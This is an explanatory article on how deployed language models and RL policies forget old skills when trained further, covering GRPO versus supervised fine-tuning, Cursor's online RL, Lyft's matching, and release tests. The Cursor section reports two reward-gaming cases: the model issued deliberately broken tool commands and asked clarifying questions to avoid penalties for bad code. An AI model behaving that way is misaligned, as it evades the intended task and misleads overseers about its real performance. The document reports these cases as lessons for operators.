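In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, an open language model, on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model to pick up a can. They used GRPO for reinforcement learning on the language model. This on-policy method samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no penalty for departing from the original model.

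The researchers measured forgetting as the drop in scores on unrelated tests, such as common sense, general knowledge and programming. For the robot, they tested how well it could still open and close drawers. Models trained more gently forget less but also learn less, so the researchers trained dozens of models each with reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning, then compared the best trade-offs each method achieved. With reinforcement learning, the old scores hardly changed as the new skill improved. Supervised fine-tuning lowered them substantially, most sharply when the new skill was mathematics. The trade-off was the same when they repeated the supervised chemistry training on models with 7 and 14 billion parameters.

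In *Retaining by Doing*, first circulated in October 2025, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) trained Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, each on following instructions, general knowledge or Countdown, a puzzle that combines given numbers to reach a target. They tested each model on the other two tasks, on mathematics and on two safety tests. A much larger Llama model wrote the answers for supervised fine-tuning. The table gives the gain on the trained task and the average drop on the others, in percentage points. A negative drop is an improvement. REINFORCE is a simpler policy-gradient method.

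| Model | Method | Instructions: gain / drop | Knowledge: gain / drop | Countdown: gain / drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | Supervised | 25.2 / 27.8 | 11.1 / 38.5 | 25.5 / 36.4 |
| Llama 8B | REINFORCE | 17.8 / 7.7 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 7.5 / −0.8 |
| Llama 8B | GRPO | 18.4 / 3.4 | 14.6 / −0.2 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B | Supervised | 24.2 / 5.6 | 9.4 / 14.6 | 10.4 / 29.2 |
| Qwen 7B | REINFORCE | 5.7 / 2.9 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 11.9 / −0.1 |
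| Qwen 7B | GRPO | 17.0 / 0.2 | 8.4 / 0.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

GRPO's largest drop is 3.4 points, while drops under supervised fine-tuning range from 5.6 to 38.5 points. GRPO also learned far more on Countdown, so it didn't retain old skills there simply by changing less. Supervised fine-tuning learned more on the instruction task, which may explain some of its extra forgetting there.

Some of the measured loss may be a change of format. After supervised training on Countdown, the Llama model's win rate in a test of general conversation fell from 41.6% to zero, but after reinforcement learning it was 42.0%. A model that answered every request as if it were a number puzzle would score zero even if it had kept its knowledge. Shenfeld and colleagues raise the same concern about benchmarks, so they also compared their models' internal representations of ordinary encyclopedia paragraphs. Similarity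 to the original model was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning, which suggests that the difference is not only in format.

### Which ingredient matters

GRPO differs from supervised fine-tuning in several ways. It trains on answers the model itself generates during training, it lowers the probability of wrong answers as well as raising that of right ones, and many versions add a KL penalty for moving away from the original model.

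On the chemistry task, Shenfeld and colleagues found that forgetting depended on where the training answers came from, not on whether the model also learned from wrong answers. One method sampled answers from the current model and trained only on the correct ones. It retained old skills about as well as GRPO. Another method learned from both right and wrong answers, but took them from a fixed collection written by other models. It forgot about as much as supervised fine-tuning.

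Chen and colleagues removed the KL penalty from GRPO and found a similar balance of gain and drop in every case except the Llama models on the instruction task. Their version of REINFORCE, which had no advantage estimate, learned less than GRPO in most cases but mostly forgot just as little. The exception was again Llama on the instruction task, where REINFORCE dropped 7.7 points and GRPO dropped 3.4. The penalty and the advantage estimate may therefore help in some cases, but neither is the main reason for the low forgetting.

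They also varied when the model wrote the answers. When the original model wrote them all before training, supervised fine-tuning on the correct ones still caused severe forgetting. The smallest Llama model, when trained on general knowledge, lost 34.6 points on its other tasks. When the model wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the prompts, supervised fine-tuning reached at least comparable accuracy with little or no forgetting. So an operator may not need new data for every update, but does need to renew the data as the model changes.

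### Staying close to the original model

The proposed explanation starts from the fact that many prompts have more than one good answer. Suppose a model gives probability 0.30 to correct answer A, 0.05 to correct answer B and 0.65 to a wrong answer. If it samples from itself and keeps only correct answers, A and B remain in their original ratio of six to one, with probabilities of about 0.86 and 0.14. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, among all distributions that are always correct, this one is closest to the original:

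$$D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, \pi_0) = -\ln(0.30+0.05) = 1.05.$$

A supervised dataset whose author always wrote B would pull the model to a distance of $-\ln 0.05 = 3.00$ for the same accuracy.

They also prove that policy gradient converges to the closest correct policy, under conditions that neural networks generally don't meet. Plain gradient steps miss that policy slightly even with a table of logits. At first, these steps raise A's logit six times as fast as B's, so the policy drifts towards using A alone, which is at a distance of 1.20, still much closer than 3.00.

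The proof also doesn't explain why training on the model's own answers, generated once and filtered, caused so much forgetting, since those answers come from exactly the closest correct distribution. But a dataset holds only a few samples per prompt, and supervised training keeps pushing the model to reproduce them. In reinforcement learning, the average update shrinks once nearly every answer is correct. The measured distances fit this account. On the instruction task, the smallest Llama model's KL divergence from the original was 52.4 after training on its own old answers and 2.6 after GRPO.

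To test the link between distance and forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network with about half a million weights. It first learned to label handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, with one input that showed which kind of picture it was seeing, much like the mode input in the grid. It then trained only on the digits, where any even label counted as correct for an even digit and any odd label for an odd one. With reinforcement learning, the network still lost some of its ability to label clothing, but more slowly than with supervised training.

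Across several hundred runs per method, the KL divergence from the original network, measured on the digits alone, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. For the language models, it accounted for 71%. The size of the weight changes predicted forgetting much less well. Even when Shenfeld and colleagues weighted the changes by Fisher information, as EWC does, the weighted changes accounted for only 58% of the variation in the small example.

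They then computed the digit labels that would keep the network as close as possible to its original behaviour and used them for supervised training. The network forgot less than it did with reinforcement learning. So reinforcement learning has no special protection against forgetting. It tends to find a solution close to the original behaviour, and supervised training can do better if its labels lead to a closer one.

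### Where the explanation falls short

The three-weight policy shows that distance on the new task can't be the whole cause of forgetting. With $k=2$, ordinary midday training cut the probability of hedging at night to 0.15, while the LCPO-style change of weights kept it at 0.98. Midday behaviour is identical in the two cases, so the KL divergence at midday is about 3.7 in both. Forgetting depends on how the change in the new regime spreads to the old one, which the divergence doesn't measure. Shenfeld and colleagues say they can't explain why larger shifts disrupt old knowledge.

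The explanation also applies less when only one action is right. In the small digit example, five labels were correct for every picture, and a language model can word a good answer in many ways. At the decisive cell of the grid, only one move was right in each mode, so A2C had no nearer solution to find. This difference is probably the main reason that on-policy training protects a language model from forgetting better than it protects a small controller.

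Chen and colleagues reproduce both outcomes in a simulation where one bell curve represents old knowledge and another represents the new task. A policy that is a single curve has to leave the old position to reach the new one, much like a policy that can't see the regime. Once trained to a fixed standard on the new task, this policy had lost 0.70 of its overlap with the old curve under reinforcement learning and 0.64 under supervised training. When the policy had two curves, reinforcement learning moved one and left the other almost intact, while supervised training reduced the overlap by 0.12. The two-curve policy also began to forget under reinforcement learning once the new task was far enough from anything it already did.

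KL divergence was a weaker predictor of forgetting in their language models, where the correlation was 0.52, which corresponds to about 27% of the variation. After training on general knowledge, the smallest Llama model dropped 34.6 points when it had learned from its own old answers and 28.9 points when it had learned from the larger model's, although its divergence was smaller in the first case. The estimates used only 100 examples each, and divergences from different tasks may not be comparable because answers differ in length. Still, measuring a small divergence does not replace testing the old skill.

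### On-policy data that did not protect the model

In self-distillation, a model (the student) learns from a copy of itself (the teacher) that also sees a solution or feedback. The student writes an answer, and the teacher estimates how likely each next word should have been. The student therefore trains on its own answers, which makes the data on-policy, and it gets a training signal at every word. In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared one such method with GRPO on mathematics, science, tool use and programming, in that order.

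With a fixed teacher, self-distillation learned mathematics better than GRPO, reaching 56.4% against 44.7%. By the end of the task sequence, its mathematics score had fallen to 34.4%, close to the original model's 32.7%, and its tool-use score was 9.9%, far below the original 48.9%. When the teacher moved slightly towards the student at every step, at the fastest rate tested, the model's scores collapsed after the third task and stayed near zero. GRPO finished above the original model in every category.

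Much of this is due to the teacher. Because it has seen a solution, it favours one line of reasoning or format even where many others are equally correct, and the student copies that preference word by word. Wang and colleagues prove that this target is generally farther from the original model than is necessary to reach the same success rate. Training a model on its own outputs is therefore not enough to prevent forgetting if the target is far from the original model.

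GRPO caused some forgetting in these experiments. Training on tool use alone lowered the model's score on logic puzzles from 81.6% to 77.4%. With self-distillation, scores fell most on tasks moderately similar to the training task, which were similar enough for the updates to affect them but not similar enough to benefit.

On-policy data can also improve a replay buffer. In *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained models on eight tasks in sequence. After each task, they had the current model answer a selection of old prompts and added the highest-scoring answers to the training data for the next task. With a budget of 1%, all the earlier tasks shared only 50 examples. The table shows results for Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters. The last column adds back the forgetting to show how well each method first learned the tasks.

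| Method | Backward transfer | Final accuracy | Average accuracy just after learning each task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, no replay | −13.9 | 55.0 | 67.2 |
| Replay of the original answers | −4.3 | 62.6 | 66.3 |
| Replay of the model's own answers | −2.3 | 65.5 | 67.5 |
| Self-distillation | −1.0 | 61.2 | 62.1 |

Replaying the model's own answers nearly halved the forgetting that remained with ordinary replay. The model trained with self-distillation forgot least, but partly because it had learned less, so this result doesn't contradict the failure of self-distillation in the other study.

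Chen, Zhu and colleagues also replayed the model's low-scoring answers, which did worse than ordinary replay. Both sets of answers came from the same model and differed only in quality, so this result shows that the replayed data must be good. The researchers take it as evidence that the benefit comes from on-policy data, but the comparison with the original answers is better evidence for that.

### Leaving a task and coming back

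None of these four studies returns a model to an earlier task after training it on another. The two from 2025 train a model on one task and test it on others, and the two from 2026 train it on a sequence of tasks once. All four therefore measure retention but not recovery time, and Ashley's digit experiments showed that retention predicts recovery time poorly. Recovery might well be quick, since *Retaining by Doing* cites earlier work in which language models regained lost abilities with little retraining.

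Most of the retained skills also came from the model's original training on huge amounts of text. A habit that a deployed model picked up last month from one group of users comes from much less training. GRPO's result over four tasks is encouraging on this point, but a model can finish with a higher score than the original model and still have lost some of what it gained along the way.

Standard benchmarks also do not conflict in the way that user groups can. One group of programmers may want short edits without comment, and another may want each change explained. Their requests can look almost the same, and the three-weight policy forgot most when its inputs were that similar. A direct test would alternate between two such groups for several rounds, score the model on both at every switch, and compare its recovery with that of a fresh copy of the original model.

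### Two coding models that learn from their users

This gap matters in practice because the software company Cursor updates models from live use. Its Tab model, which predicts a programmer's next edit, handles more than 400 million requests a day. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, cite it as a successful case of reinforcement learning that continues after deployment.

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, a company post from September 2025, describe the method as policy gradient. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and silence 0. If the user would accept with probability $p$, showing the suggestion earns on average

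$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

so the best policy makes a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward also takes account of the size of the suggestion and possible jumps to other places in the code.

Each update needs data from the current model, so Cursor releases a new checkpoint, collects users' responses and trains again. The first two steps take 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both figures are relative, users accepted about 1% more suggestions in total ($0.79 \times 1.28 = 1.01$), so the model improved mainly by making fewer unwanted suggestions. The post describes no checks before release and no test for forgetting.

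Composer, Cursor's model for longer programming tasks, has a similar loop. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a March 2026 post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports a new checkpoint as often as every five hours. In each cycle, Cursor turns billions of tokens (small pieces of text) from user interactions into rewards and adjusts all the model's weights. It then tests the new version on a set of benchmarks, including its own programming benchmark, CursorBench, and releases it if there is no significant regression. In a live comparison using Composer 1.5, users kept the model's edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and responses came 10.3% faster.

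In the post, Cursor reports two cases of reward gaming. Cursor at first discarded training examples in which the model issued an invalid command to a tool. The model then learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided a negative reward. Cursor fixed the problem by counting those examples as failures. In the second case, the model could avoid a penalty for bad code by asking a clarifying question instead of writing any. The share of responses with edits fell steeply until Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward. On a chart of editing rates, this decline could look like forgetting, but it happened because the reward favoured not editing.

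The CursorBench check could catch some forgetting, if the benchmark covers the lost skill and the loss from one checkpoint to the next is large enough. Suppose each checkpoint loses 0.2 points and the check detects only a drop of at least one point from the previous version. After 25 checkpoints, or just over five days, the model would have lost five points without triggering the check. The post doesn't say which earlier version Cursor uses for comparison, and it reports no test on earlier user groups or task mixes.

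The live gains also can't show whether the model forgot, because they are averages over the people using the product at the time. If edits for a group with 5% of the traffic survived 20% less often, a gain of about 3.5% for everyone else would still produce the reported average gain of 2.28%. A group that had stopped using the product wouldn't be included in the average.

There are reasons to expect Cursor's models to forget less than the grid agent. Their training data are fresh, and Cursor built the later Composer 2 and 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open model that already had broad abilities. Daily shifts between time zones are also short. A group away for 12 hours misses six to eight Tab updates, about as many as each workload received on the proxy's fast schedule, where a single policy performed well, but a group away for three months misses more than a thousand. Cursor is also exploring versions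 of Composer for particular organisations or kinds of work. Separate weights for each would avoid the grid agent's problem, but a single model trained to specialise in each in turn would have it too.

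## Deciding whether a deployed policy should keep learning, and running one that does

Cursor updates its models every few hours. Other operators freeze a policy before deploying it, or periodically retrain it on data from every known regime and replace the old version. A policy managed in any of these ways can perform poorly when a regime returns.

| Choice | Likely failure | Conditions that favour it |
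|---|---|---|
| Freeze the policy | It goes out of date, or meets a regime missing from its training | Conditions change little, and mistakes are costly |
| Retrain on all regimes | It goes out of date between releases, or learns from old data that no longer apply | Conditions drift slowly, and data or a simulator exist for every regime |
| Update continuously | It forgets absent regimes, or learns from a faulty reward | Conditions change quickly and in new ways, and rewards are prompt and reliable |

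Retraining avoids forgetting only if the data include the regimes that are currently absent. If an operator fine-tunes each month on only that month's data, the policy still forgets as the grid agent did, but more slowly.

Suppose that a policy's success rate falls by $d$ percentage points for each day it goes without an update. With weekly retraining, the average loss is $3.5d$ points. Suppose also that a continuously updated policy keeps up with the drift but forgets old regimes, so its success rate is 20 points lower during the first hour of every 12-hour regime. Its average loss is 1.7 points, so weekly retraining is better if $d$ is below about 0.5. If $d$ is 1, continuous updating is better than weekly retraining, but daily retraining is better than both, with an average loss of only 0.5 points. An operator can estimate the loss from drift by running a frozen copy for a while, and the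 loss from forgetting by measuring how the learner performs each time a regime returns.

### The argument for never stopping

Behdin and colleagues argue that a deployed agent should keep learning if it can't reach the best policy with its available memory, computing power and experience, and it still receives a reward that its operator can trust. They call this "measurable deployment". If no policy within reach is best in every situation, an agent that settles on one gives up reward it could have gained by adapting. An engine that has solved checkers is an exception because it has nothing left to learn.

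The conditions a policy faces can change after deployment for several reasons. The agent's own actions can alter its environment, as when recommendations change what people like. The environment also changes on its own, sometimes in daily or seasonal cycles. Operators revise their goals, and situations arise that nobody foresaw.

For a system like the proxy, the weak point in the argument is the claim that the best policy is out of reach. Mao and colleagues proved that one fixed policy can be optimal when the context is visible. A network with fewer than 1,000 weights also handled all three proxy workloads when they alternated quickly. The claim is more plausible for a robot in an open environment than for a proxy whose traffic stays within a known range.

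Behdin and colleagues used a simulated pendulum with a rusting hinge to show how freezing a policy can hurt its performance. The agent applied one of seven torques to swing a rod upright and keep it there, while friction grew roughly with the square of time. It learned action values from its own experience in a single run of 250,000 steps. Every 30,000 steps, the researchers saved a copy and ran it without further learning. Copies saved after the agent had mastered the task did as well as the agent that kept learning when the hinge stayed clean, but they got worse when it rusted because they had never learned the larger torques they now needed. The agent that kept learning stayed close to its best performance. The pattern held across 30 runs.

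Friction only increases in this test, so the agent loses nothing by forgetting how to handle a clean hinge. Oiling the hinge partway through would restore the original low friction and show how long the learner takes to readjust. The agent can't observe the friction directly, and the researchers did not test a frozen policy trained across a range of friction levels. The results therefore show that a policy trained under old conditions can fail under new ones, but not that continuous learning beats training across a range of conditions.

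### What Lyft's system shows

The ride-hailing company Lyft provides better evidence that learning in service can work. Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023), in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*, describe how its system matches waiting riders to available drivers every few seconds. It gives each possible match a weight:

$$\Delta = r + (1-p)\bigl(\gamma^{d}V(s') - V(s)\bigr).$$

Here $r$ is the expected fare, $p$ the chance of cancellation, $d$ the length of the trip, and $V$ a driver's expected earnings from a given place and time onwards. Ignoring cancellations and discounting, suppose a driver's current position is worth \$30. A \$20 trip to a place worth \$24 has a weight of 14, while a \$16 trip to a place worth \$36 has a weight of 22. The system ranks the cheaper trip higher because it leaves the driver in a more valuable position. After each round of matches, the system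 adjusts $V$ to fit what happened.

In a month-long test across Lyft's markets in 2021, requests that found no driver fell by 13% and rider cancellations by 3%. Lyft estimates that the system adds more than \$30 million in revenue a year, and has adopted it everywhere. The values also adapted quickly. In Miami they rose above the previous week's on New Year's Eve, when drivers were scarce, and matched them again by the last two days.

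Behdin and colleagues credit the gains to learning in service, but Lyft's test compared the new system with an older matching method that was also more short-sighted. Nobody ran the new system with frozen or weekly retrained values, so the test can't separate the effects of the two changes, and some of the \$30 million may come from looking further ahead.

Lyft's model is also less prone to forgetting than a neural network. Each value is a weighted sum of entries for places, times, vehicle types and their combinations. An update on Monday night does not change the entry for "downtown on Tuesday morning", much as the grid's table kept its two modes separate, but it does change any entry that all hours share. Azagirre and colleagues considered deep networks too opaque for such a critical system, so their success is weak evidence of how a neural policy would behave when a market returns to earlier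 conditions.

Behdin and colleagues treat forgetting as a difficulty of particular algorithms, not part of the problem to be solved. The distinction is sound, but an operator has to deploy a particular algorithm. Even if the best possible agent never stops learning, the agent the operator can build may do worse than a frozen copy of itself. Behdin and colleagues sensibly recommend monitoring, fallback policies and deliberately changing the conditions during development. This would catch forgetting before deployment only if the development tests also bring old conditions back, and they don't ask for tests on inactive regimes.

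They accept retraining as a form of continual learning, although their title suggests stronger opposition. They object mainly when people, rather than the agent, decide when to retrain.

### When freezing or retraining is the better choice

A frozen policy's behaviour stays the same, so engineers can test it at length, list its failures and rely on the results while conditions stay within the tested range. Each update to a learning policy makes some of its test results out of date. Behdin and colleagues point out that a frozen policy becomes unsafe as the world changes unless people step in, but an operator can usually see that decline in current performance. Forgetting doesn't show there because it affects regimes that are currently absent.

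Continuous learning also needs a reward that arrives soon and measures the right thing. Gazi and colleagues describe HeartSteps, a phone-based programme that suggests walks to people who need more exercise. Its aim is lasting activity, but the reward available is the number of steps in the next 30 minutes. Frequent prompts might raise that number today but drive people away within a month. For the second version, the researchers used data from the first to estimate the longer-term effects offline and added the estimate to the short-term reward. Learning those effects during deployment from each person's few, noisy observations would have been too unreliable. Behdin and colleagues acknowledge that their argument does not cover missing or untrustworthy rewards.

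Between deployments, the HeartSteps team also removed suggestions that didn't work, added sensors and recruited different groups of people. A learning algorithm can't make such changes by itself, because they alter its inputs and its possible actions. In clinical trials, researchers often have to fix the learning algorithm and all its settings in advance, since changing them midway would invalidate the results. The policy can still learn during the trial, but only through that algorithm.

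A compromise is to keep a frozen policy in control while a copy trains on the data the frozen policy collects. The copy takes over only after passing tests. This suits off-policy methods best, because an on-policy copy would have to be released to collect a fresh batch of data after only a few training steps.

### Whether agents forget safety limits too

A policy that forgets how to earn reward may also forget how to stay within a safety limit. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* tests this with eight on-policy methods and five random seeds. A two-legged robot and a four-legged robot learn to run below a speed limit while the researchers remove or restore legs every million steps. A robot arm learns to turn off a tap, push a button and close a drawer, spending two million steps on each task, and then repeats the sequence. A coffee mug stands in the way,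 and tilting it adds to the safety cost.

The table shows four of the methods. CPO limits the expected safety cost at each update. Safe EWC combines PPO with elastic weight consolidation and subtracts five times the safety cost from the reward. Forgetting is the average drop in performance when a task restarts, scaled by how much the agent had gained on that task.

| Method | Two-legged robot: reward | Forgetting | Safety cost | Arm: success | Forgetting | Safety cost |
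|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 0.24 | 7,368 | 89% | 0.44 | 112,210 |
| PPO with EWC | 2,037 | 0.24 | 6,423 | 88% | 0.37 | 130,253 |
| CPO | 1,536 | 0.59 | 496 | 85% | 0.56 | 68,818 |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 0.18 | 393 | 14% | 0.07 | 25,014 |

On the two-legged robot, CPO's safety cost was 93% lower than PPO's, but CPO forgot more than twice as much. The most direct evidence about safety comes from the arm, where CPO's safety cost jumped when the task first changed from the tap to the button, and again when the button task returned. The mug rule had not changed, and the agent had already trained on the button task with the mug present, so it had probably lost some of its safe behaviour.

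Safe EWC avoided these jumps, but it completed only 14% of the arm's tasks, and an arm that completes so few has fewer chances to tip the mug. The arm's average costs are also weak evidence, because PPO's standard deviation was more than twice its average.

The speed limit creates a similar problem, since a robot that has forgotten how to run will also stay under it. On the two-legged robot, PPO with a replay buffer had a low safety cost of 667 but earned only a quarter of ordinary PPO's reward. An operator therefore needs to see both the reward and the safety cost for each regime, because a low safety cost alone may reflect a lost skill rather than caution.

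When the study's researchers moved the safety penalty from the reward to the training loss, the results matched PPO with EWC to the last printed digit. They suggest that the penalty was too weak compared with the other terms, but it may have had no effect at all. Recorded costs are fixed numbers that don't depend on the current weights, so adding them to the loss leaves its gradient unchanged. An engineer who adds a safety penalty can check for this by comparing the gradient with and without it.

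### Testing an update before release

Each update should pass a test on every known regime, including inactive ones, before it takes control. The operator sets a minimum performance and a maximum safety cost for each regime. These limits should refer to a fixed, accepted level, because comparing each update only with the previous version lets small losses add up, as the calculation for Cursor's checkpoints showed.

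A release test may need more episodes than a probe meant to detect only large losses. Suppose the proxy's policy used to succeed in 90% of night-time tests and the limit is 87%. The operator releases an update only if the results show with 95% confidence that its success rate is above the limit. A policy that still succeeds 90% of the time will fail this check more than half the time with 300 test episodes, but will pass about nine times in ten with 1,000.

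Testing an update on many regimes creates false alarms. If each of 20 tests wrongly rejects a sound update 5% of the time, 64% of sound updates will fail at least one. Repeating only the failed tests with new episodes, and rejecting an update only if it fails the same test twice, lowers this to about 5%. The retry also makes a bad update more likely to pass, so the operator shouldn't allow a third attempt.

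If there is no simulator, the operator can store situations from each regime and compare the new policy's action probabilities in them with those of an accepted version. A large change shows which situations someone should check, but it does not prove that the update is worse.

The operator should also keep the best accepted version for each regime, along with its critic and optimiser state. If the live policy does badly when a regime returns, the operator can switch to the saved version at once. That version should usually run frozen for that visit, because training it further and keeping the result would discard everything the newer policy has since learned about other regimes. Meanwhile, the operator can train the newer policy on mixed data and repeat the release test.

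### Comparing versions in service

Live comparisons catch problems that a simulator misses, but splitting the requests evenly between two versions can give misleading results. Two policies at the proxy would share the same queues, so a bad one would slow down the other's requests. Lyft had the same difficulty because its riders share one pool of drivers, so it switched the whole system between the old and new methods. In a simplified version of its design, a coin toss decides which method runs in the first hour of each pair, the other runs in the second, and the order reverses the following week.

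Most of Lyft's measures took two to three hours to settle after a switch, so Azagirre and colleagues needed periods longer than four hours and discarded the data around each switch. Discarding that data can hide forgetting. Suppose daytime traffic returns to the proxy at eight in the morning, the learning policy takes over then, and the operator discards the first two hours. If the policy recovers by ten, the comparison will miss the forgetting. Switching to the learning policy at five would let the system settle before the traffic changes, so the results would include the recovery.

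When a regime returns, the most informative comparison is between the learner and a frozen version saved the last time that regime occurred. If the learner has forgotten, the frozen version should perform better at first. If the learner performs better from the start, conditions have probably changed since the regime last occurred and the updates have helped. In the first hours after the return, the operator should compare results with earlier results from the same regime, over periods of minutes rather than days.

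### Working through the proxy's override

Tests and comparisons take time, and a bad policy can do damage within seconds. Hamadanian and colleagues (2022) therefore gave their simulated proxy an override. When any server's queue passes 50 jobs, the override takes control and turns hedging off. It returns control once every queue is below 3 jobs.

Suppose each server can finish 100 jobs a second and receives 60. A faulty policy duplicates every request, and the servers process both copies, so each receives 120 jobs a second and its queue grows by 20 a second. The queue climbs from 3 to 50 in about 2.4 seconds. The override then stops the duplicates, and the queue shrinks by 40 jobs a second, falling below 3 after another 1.2 seconds. Control returns to the faulty policy, and the cycle repeats.

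The wide gap between the two thresholds keeps control from switching constantly. If the override ended at 49, the faulty policy would push the queue past 50 again almost at once.

The agent might not learn to escape long queues. In this example, a queue of more than 30 jobs takes over 300 milliseconds to clear, which is longer than the longest timeout available. Every timeout therefore leads to a duplicate, and only turning hedging off will help. While the agent is learning this, the queues grow to lengths it has never seen. In some training runs without the override, queues grew beyond tens of thousands of jobs and the agent never learned to control them. Even in less extreme cases, delays could be ten times as long as the worst delays with the override.

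The override can also act as an alarm. The faulty policy in the example triggers it every 3.5 seconds, and the override is active a third of the time. If the override used to be active close to none of the time in one regime and is now active much of the time, this suggests that the policy has forgotten that regime.

However, the queue limit can't detect every bad policy. A policy that never hedges may keep queues short but still leave many users waiting behind stalled servers. The operator therefore needs a second limit, on response times, that restores a saved version of the policy when it is exceeded for several minutes. An on-policy learner also has to exclude the override's actions from its gradient, because the policy did not choose them.

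A policy can regain control in stages. In their video-streaming study, Hamadanian and colleagues at first let the policy choose the bitrate only when the viewer had plenty of video buffered, and used a standard rule at riskier moments. They lowered the required buffer to zero over 2,000 epochs. An operator could do the same when a regime returns after a long absence, starting with the decisions that can do the least harm.

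### A cooling plant through the year

Conditions in large buildings follow daily, weekly and seasonal cycles, and the buildings' ordinary controls provide a fallback. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, tested a learning controller at two sites on the chiller plants, which cool water for air conditioning. Every five minutes the controller reads 50 measurements and chooses 12 settings. Neural networks predict how much energy many possible actions would use and whether each would break a comfort or equipment limit. The controller discards actions that seem likely to break a limit, then usually picks the remaining action with the lowest predicted energy use, but sometimes explores. The system retrains the networks every day on all the data collected so far rather than updating them continuously.

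Compared with a well-tuned set of rules, the controller used 9% less energy at a university and 13% less at a building with shops, flats and a clinic. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes these as two field experiments, not a lasting rollout. The savings grew over time, but Luo and colleagues can't say whether more data, software fixes or cooler weather caused the increase. Each test lasted three months, so weekdays and weekends recurred many times, but no season did.

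*Adapting to Change*, a 2025 study of models that predict building temperatures, argues that forgetting is not a major concern in buildings because a model only has to perform well in its new conditions. This is reasonable after a renovation, since the building won't return to its old state. It is less convincing for seasons, because next summer's conditions will be much like last summer's.

To run such a controller all year, the operator first needs a list of regimes. Luo and colleagues grouped hours by outdoor temperature and cooling load, and compared the two controllers only within the same group. The operator could use those groups as regimes, dividing them further by cooling mode for plants that have two. Compressors do the cooling in mild and hot weather, but some plants can turn them off in cold weather and use outside air instead (free cooling), which changes the available actions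 and limits.

A learning controller collects little data in rare modes. If free cooling runs on 20 days a year and the learning controller operates on half of them, it collects 2,880 samples in that mode, about 5% of its yearly total. Luo and colleagues preferred to train on the learning controller's own data because the rule-based controller hardly varied its settings. A new learning controller would have none of its own data on free cooling before its first winter, so the rule-based controller should keep running that mode except during short trials.

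The release test can't rely on a simulator, because Luo and colleagues had none accurate enough. They also found that a model could predict energy use well while ignoring the controller's actions, which makes it useless for choosing actions. They therefore wrote tests based on engineering knowledge. One takes a situation where the chillers are set to 42°F and checks how the predicted energy use changes if the setting moves half a degree up or down. An operator can run such tests in July on stored winter situations to find out, months before winter returns, whether the model has forgotten the winter regime.

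In the live tests, the learning controller and the rules ran on alternate days. Because a week has an odd number of days, each controller ran on each day of the week once a fortnight. Luo and colleagues dropped the two hours after each handover, which leaves 92% of the data. When cold weather returns, the operator should compare hourly energy use with last winter's at the same temperature and load, and go back to the rules if energy use exceeds the limit.

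Maintenance can make last winter's figures a poor basis for comparison. Dirt gradually makes a chiller less efficient, and cleaning restores its efficiency at once. Recalibrating a sensor suddenly shifts its readings. Without a dated record of such work, the operator could mistake a change in the equipment for a change in the policy.

### How regulators treat learning in service

Regulators generally accept changes more readily if the developer has described them in advance. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance covers models that stop learning before approval, but not models that keep learning in operation.

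The US Food and Drug Administration can authorise a "predetermined change control plan" along with a medical device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the intended changes, how it will test them and what risks they carry. Changes that follow the plan don't need a new application.

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, takes a similar approach to high-risk systems that keep learning. Such a system normally needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, but changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. Providers must also reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later training. Regulators are still revising these rules, so an operator should check the current texts before relying on them. The list of regimes, the limit for each and the release tests would supply much of the technical content for a plan of this kind.
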